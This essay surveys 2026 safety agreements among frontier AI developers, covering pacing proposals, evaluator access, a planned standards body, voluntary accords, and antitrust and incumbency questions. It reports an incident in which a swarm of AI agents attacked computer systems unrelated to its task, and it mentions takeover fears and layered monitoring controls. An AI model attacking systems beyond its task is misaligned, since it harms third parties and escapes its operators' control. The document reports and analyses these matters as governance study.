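OpenAI made the earliest and most far-reaching promise in its Charter, which Willison (2026) dates to April 2018. It said that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. The clause, which the policy database AGORA reproduces, left the details to later agreements and suggested only one trigger, a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

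A developer would keep such a promise only if it valued the other project's success highly. Suppose the prize is worth 100, and carrying on would cost OpenAI 10 and give it a 40% chance of winning, with the safer project winning otherwise. Let w again be the value OpenAI puts on the rival's win, as a fraction of the value it puts on its own. Stepping aside is worth 100w and carrying on is worth 40 + 60w − 10, so OpenAI should step aside only if w is above 0.75. If carrying on also brought a 20% risk of a catastrophe that destroyed the prize for both projects, the threshold would fall to 0.42.

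OpenAI's principles of April 2026 omit its promise to step aside, and Euronews (2026) reported that the company would no longer do so. OpenAI gave up little by keeping the promise while AGI seemed distant, but it would have had to give up the most once the promise applied.

The next arrangements required much less of their members. Four developers set up the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, in July 2023. By 2025 its members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, the Forum supports a fund for independent safety research and runs a voluntary information-sharing scheme for members. Few details of the scheme are public, so outsiders cannot tell whether a member is withholding information.

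In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. They tested only models that were already public, so the exchange could not reveal a hidden lead. The two companies may have been close to agreeing on a deeper exchange. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reports that those negotiations took place before a series of cybersecurity incidents involving OpenAI's technology.

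### Autumn 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive shifted the discussion from testing to speed with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to its task. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

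Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He wrote that some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

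*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably. Employees in the industry added pressure with a statement on pacing, though they cannot commit their companies. On 23 September, Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) describes this as a rare moment of agreement but says other forces were still pushing for speed. Six days after the speech, OpenAI presented a range of more autonomous products, and it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in new funding. This does not prove that OpenAI broke its word, because nobody had agreed on how to measure a slowdown.

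Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been discussing a joint standards body before the essay appeared, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. They first wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three then planned to go ahead without the government and hoped to launch the body by early 2027.

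*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a body, whose name is provisional, that would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies modelled it on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA can fine brokers or bar them from the industry, and the law requires most of them to belong to it. The new body's powers were still undecided in late September, and without a law requiring membership, a developer that disliked a ruling could leave.

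On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, together with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor each model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use
- an internal team that checks that those controls work
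- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees all of this and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary, with no penalties and no limit on speed, so Gan's model predicts that it will not slow the race. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord's text leaves open the possibility of later legislation.

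Independent evaluation has advanced further than any other part of Amodei's plan. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff had received employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in mid-November with four outside assessors, including METR. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), the assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

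In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) then asked for legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He still considered a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

The two latest arrangements are narrower. On 9 November, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the text has no deadlines or common risk limits, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

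On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI published the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. The companies had found weaknesses in cryptography and reported them to the US government. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency asked both companies to pause this research, but the statement did not announce a pause.

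### What rivals agree on

| Arrangement | Standing in early December 2026 | What it covers | Would rivals see a breach? | Penalty for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Charter clause | Left out of the 2026 principles | Giving up the race | Hardly, because the trigger was vague | None |
| Frontier Model Forum | Voluntary scheme, few public details | Information | Hardly, because a member can stay silent | None known |
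| OpenAI–Anthropic cross-evaluation | Completed in 2025 | Testing of public models | Yes, if a partner refused access | The other can stop too |
| Embedded evaluators | Under way at Anthropic, agreed at OpenAI | Testing and internal practices | Possibly, through published reports | Bad publicity |
| Standards Authority | Planned for launch by early 2027 | Standards | Possibly, through certified auditors | Not yet settled |
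| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | Safety controls and audits | Only if companies release audit results | None |
| Paris Call | Signed by ten companies | Incident alerts and some testing | Rarely, because a company can hide an incident | None known |
| Cryptography statement | Just published | Access to dangerous findings | Partly, by testing public models | None announced |

Contest models predict that rivals will agree most easily on measures that leave their relative positions unchanged and offer little reward for cheating. Take three equal developers with a prize of 100 and r = 1. If audits use up 5% of each developer's effort, each still has a one-in-three chance of winning. A developer that secretly skips its audit raises its chance to 34.5%, which is worth 1.1. Cheating on an agreement to halve spending would gain it up to 5.7. An agreement to slow down by cutting spending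 therefore needs better monitoring and a stronger penalty than an agreement on audits.

The table fits this prediction. The current arrangements involve sharing information and tests or setting standards for safety work, and none has a known penalty beyond the loss of cooperation or reputation. The only promise in the table to give up a competitive position was OpenAI's, which set no firm condition for when it would apply and which OpenAI has since dropped from its principles.

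Equal speed limits also favor the leader. Suppose the leader is ahead by six months of full-speed work. If everyone drops to half speed, the follower needs twelve months to reach the leader's current level, so the leader can sell the better model for twice as long. If everyone must stop at the leader's current level, the follower catches up in six months and the lead disappears. Leaders should therefore prefer limits on speed, and followers limits on capability. Amodei, whose company leads, wrote that coordinated pacing would allow time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

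Developers may also accept safety measures because the measures help them compete. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says those companies then become more interested in the same practices. OpenAI adopted embedded evaluators a month after Anthropic did, which looks like an example, though OpenAI was also under pressure from its own incidents.

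The record cannot show that relative position is the main reason for the pattern. Agreements on information and testing are also easier to carry out, and competition law makes agreements on speed risky for the companies that sign them. If Congress removed that legal risk and the developers still made no agreement on speed, contest theory's explanation would look much stronger.

### Why competition law treats speed differently

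Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements in restraint of trade. Courts condemn some agreements automatically, such as those to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms. Safety does not easily count as such a benefit. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

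An agreement to delay models or limit their capabilities looks like a restriction of output, while a shared test for dangerous capabilities leaves each developer free to decide what to build and when to sell it. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* applies this distinction to four versions of Alaga and Schuett's pausing scheme, in which developers stop work on a type of model after one such model fails a safety test.

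| Version | Why a developer pauses | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Its own decision, perhaps under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among the developers | High, because it resembles an output restriction |
| Mutual auditor | A notice from an auditor that each developer hired separately | Considerable, with some argument for the rule of reason |
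| Legal requirement | A law or regulation | None |

The safest version that developers can adopt without the government is therefore the easiest for a rival to abandon. Under the old Charter clause, OpenAI could have stopped competing unilaterally, but it would have needed the other project's consent to assist it, and a court might have treated the result as an unlawful agreement.

US law already allows some joint work. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts apply the rule of reason to qualifying research ventures and to the work of standards bodies, so these are not automatically illegal, but courts can still find them unlawful. Gan notes that even the regular meetings promised in the White House accord may raise antitrust concerns.

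A friendly government could not remove the risk by promising not to prosecute, because state attorneys general and private parties can sue too. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers have already sued, accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google of agreeing to slow AI development. Their complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need a waiver and Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs will have to show that there was an agreement, since companies can lawfully reach the same decision independently. But the case gives executives a reason to say less in public about slowing down, which would make it harder for rivals to learn each other's intentions.

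In July 2026, Senators Banks and Schiff introduced a bill that would exempt some safety cooperation from antitrust law. Amodei wants the government to mediate between developers, or at least to allow cooperation through a standards body or waivers. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, does not expect to need a waiver. He points out that airlines may already share sensitive safety information, and the Obama administration said that companies could share information about cyber threats.

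Amodei and Lehane may both be right, because Lehane's precedents concern information and don't cover the hardest part of Amodei's plan, which concerns speed. Congress could avoid the need for an exemption by setting the speed limit itself. That looked unlikely to happen soon, since Senate majority leader John Thune said in September that passing anything in the near term would be "challenging".

### Does safety cooperation protect incumbents?

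Critics suspect that the largest developers want to use safety to keep competitors out. Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, called their proposals "a cartel by another name". FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, because the regulations could shield them from new competitors. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse and proposes another way to structure safety talks. Karpf objects to letting Amodei set the pace while his company is winning.

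In the contest model, an agreement that only slowed the leaders' own development would not hurt an outsider such as Cohere, because an outsider gains when its rivals reduce their effort, as C does when A and B merge. Customers are more likely to lose, because they would wait longer for better models, and the four consumers who sued complain about this kind of slowdown. Gomez's charge makes more sense for rules that outsiders must also follow. If an audit cost every developer $10 million a year, that would be about 4% of Cohere's 2025 revenue, but only about 0.03% of what SpaceX's AI business would take in over a year at its recent quarterly rate.

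The companies mainly reply that the danger is real and that they have accepted burdens themselves. Anthropic gave evaluators access before any law required it. OpenAI also supports the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would require only the top developers to allow independent audits. A size threshold like this addresses much of the objection about costs, as long as it rises as the frontier advances and does not catch small companies later.

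The objection about who writes the rules remains, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned the Standards Authority among themselves and could choose tests that suit their own methods or certify auditors that smaller rivals cannot afford. Independent directors, public standards and a right of appeal would reduce that risk without requiring the developers to stop cooperating. A competition authority could also approve shared testing while refusing to exempt agreements on prices, customers or the timing of commercial releases. But refusing to exempt agreements on release timing would rule out much of what Amodei means by pacing, unless a public body set the pace.
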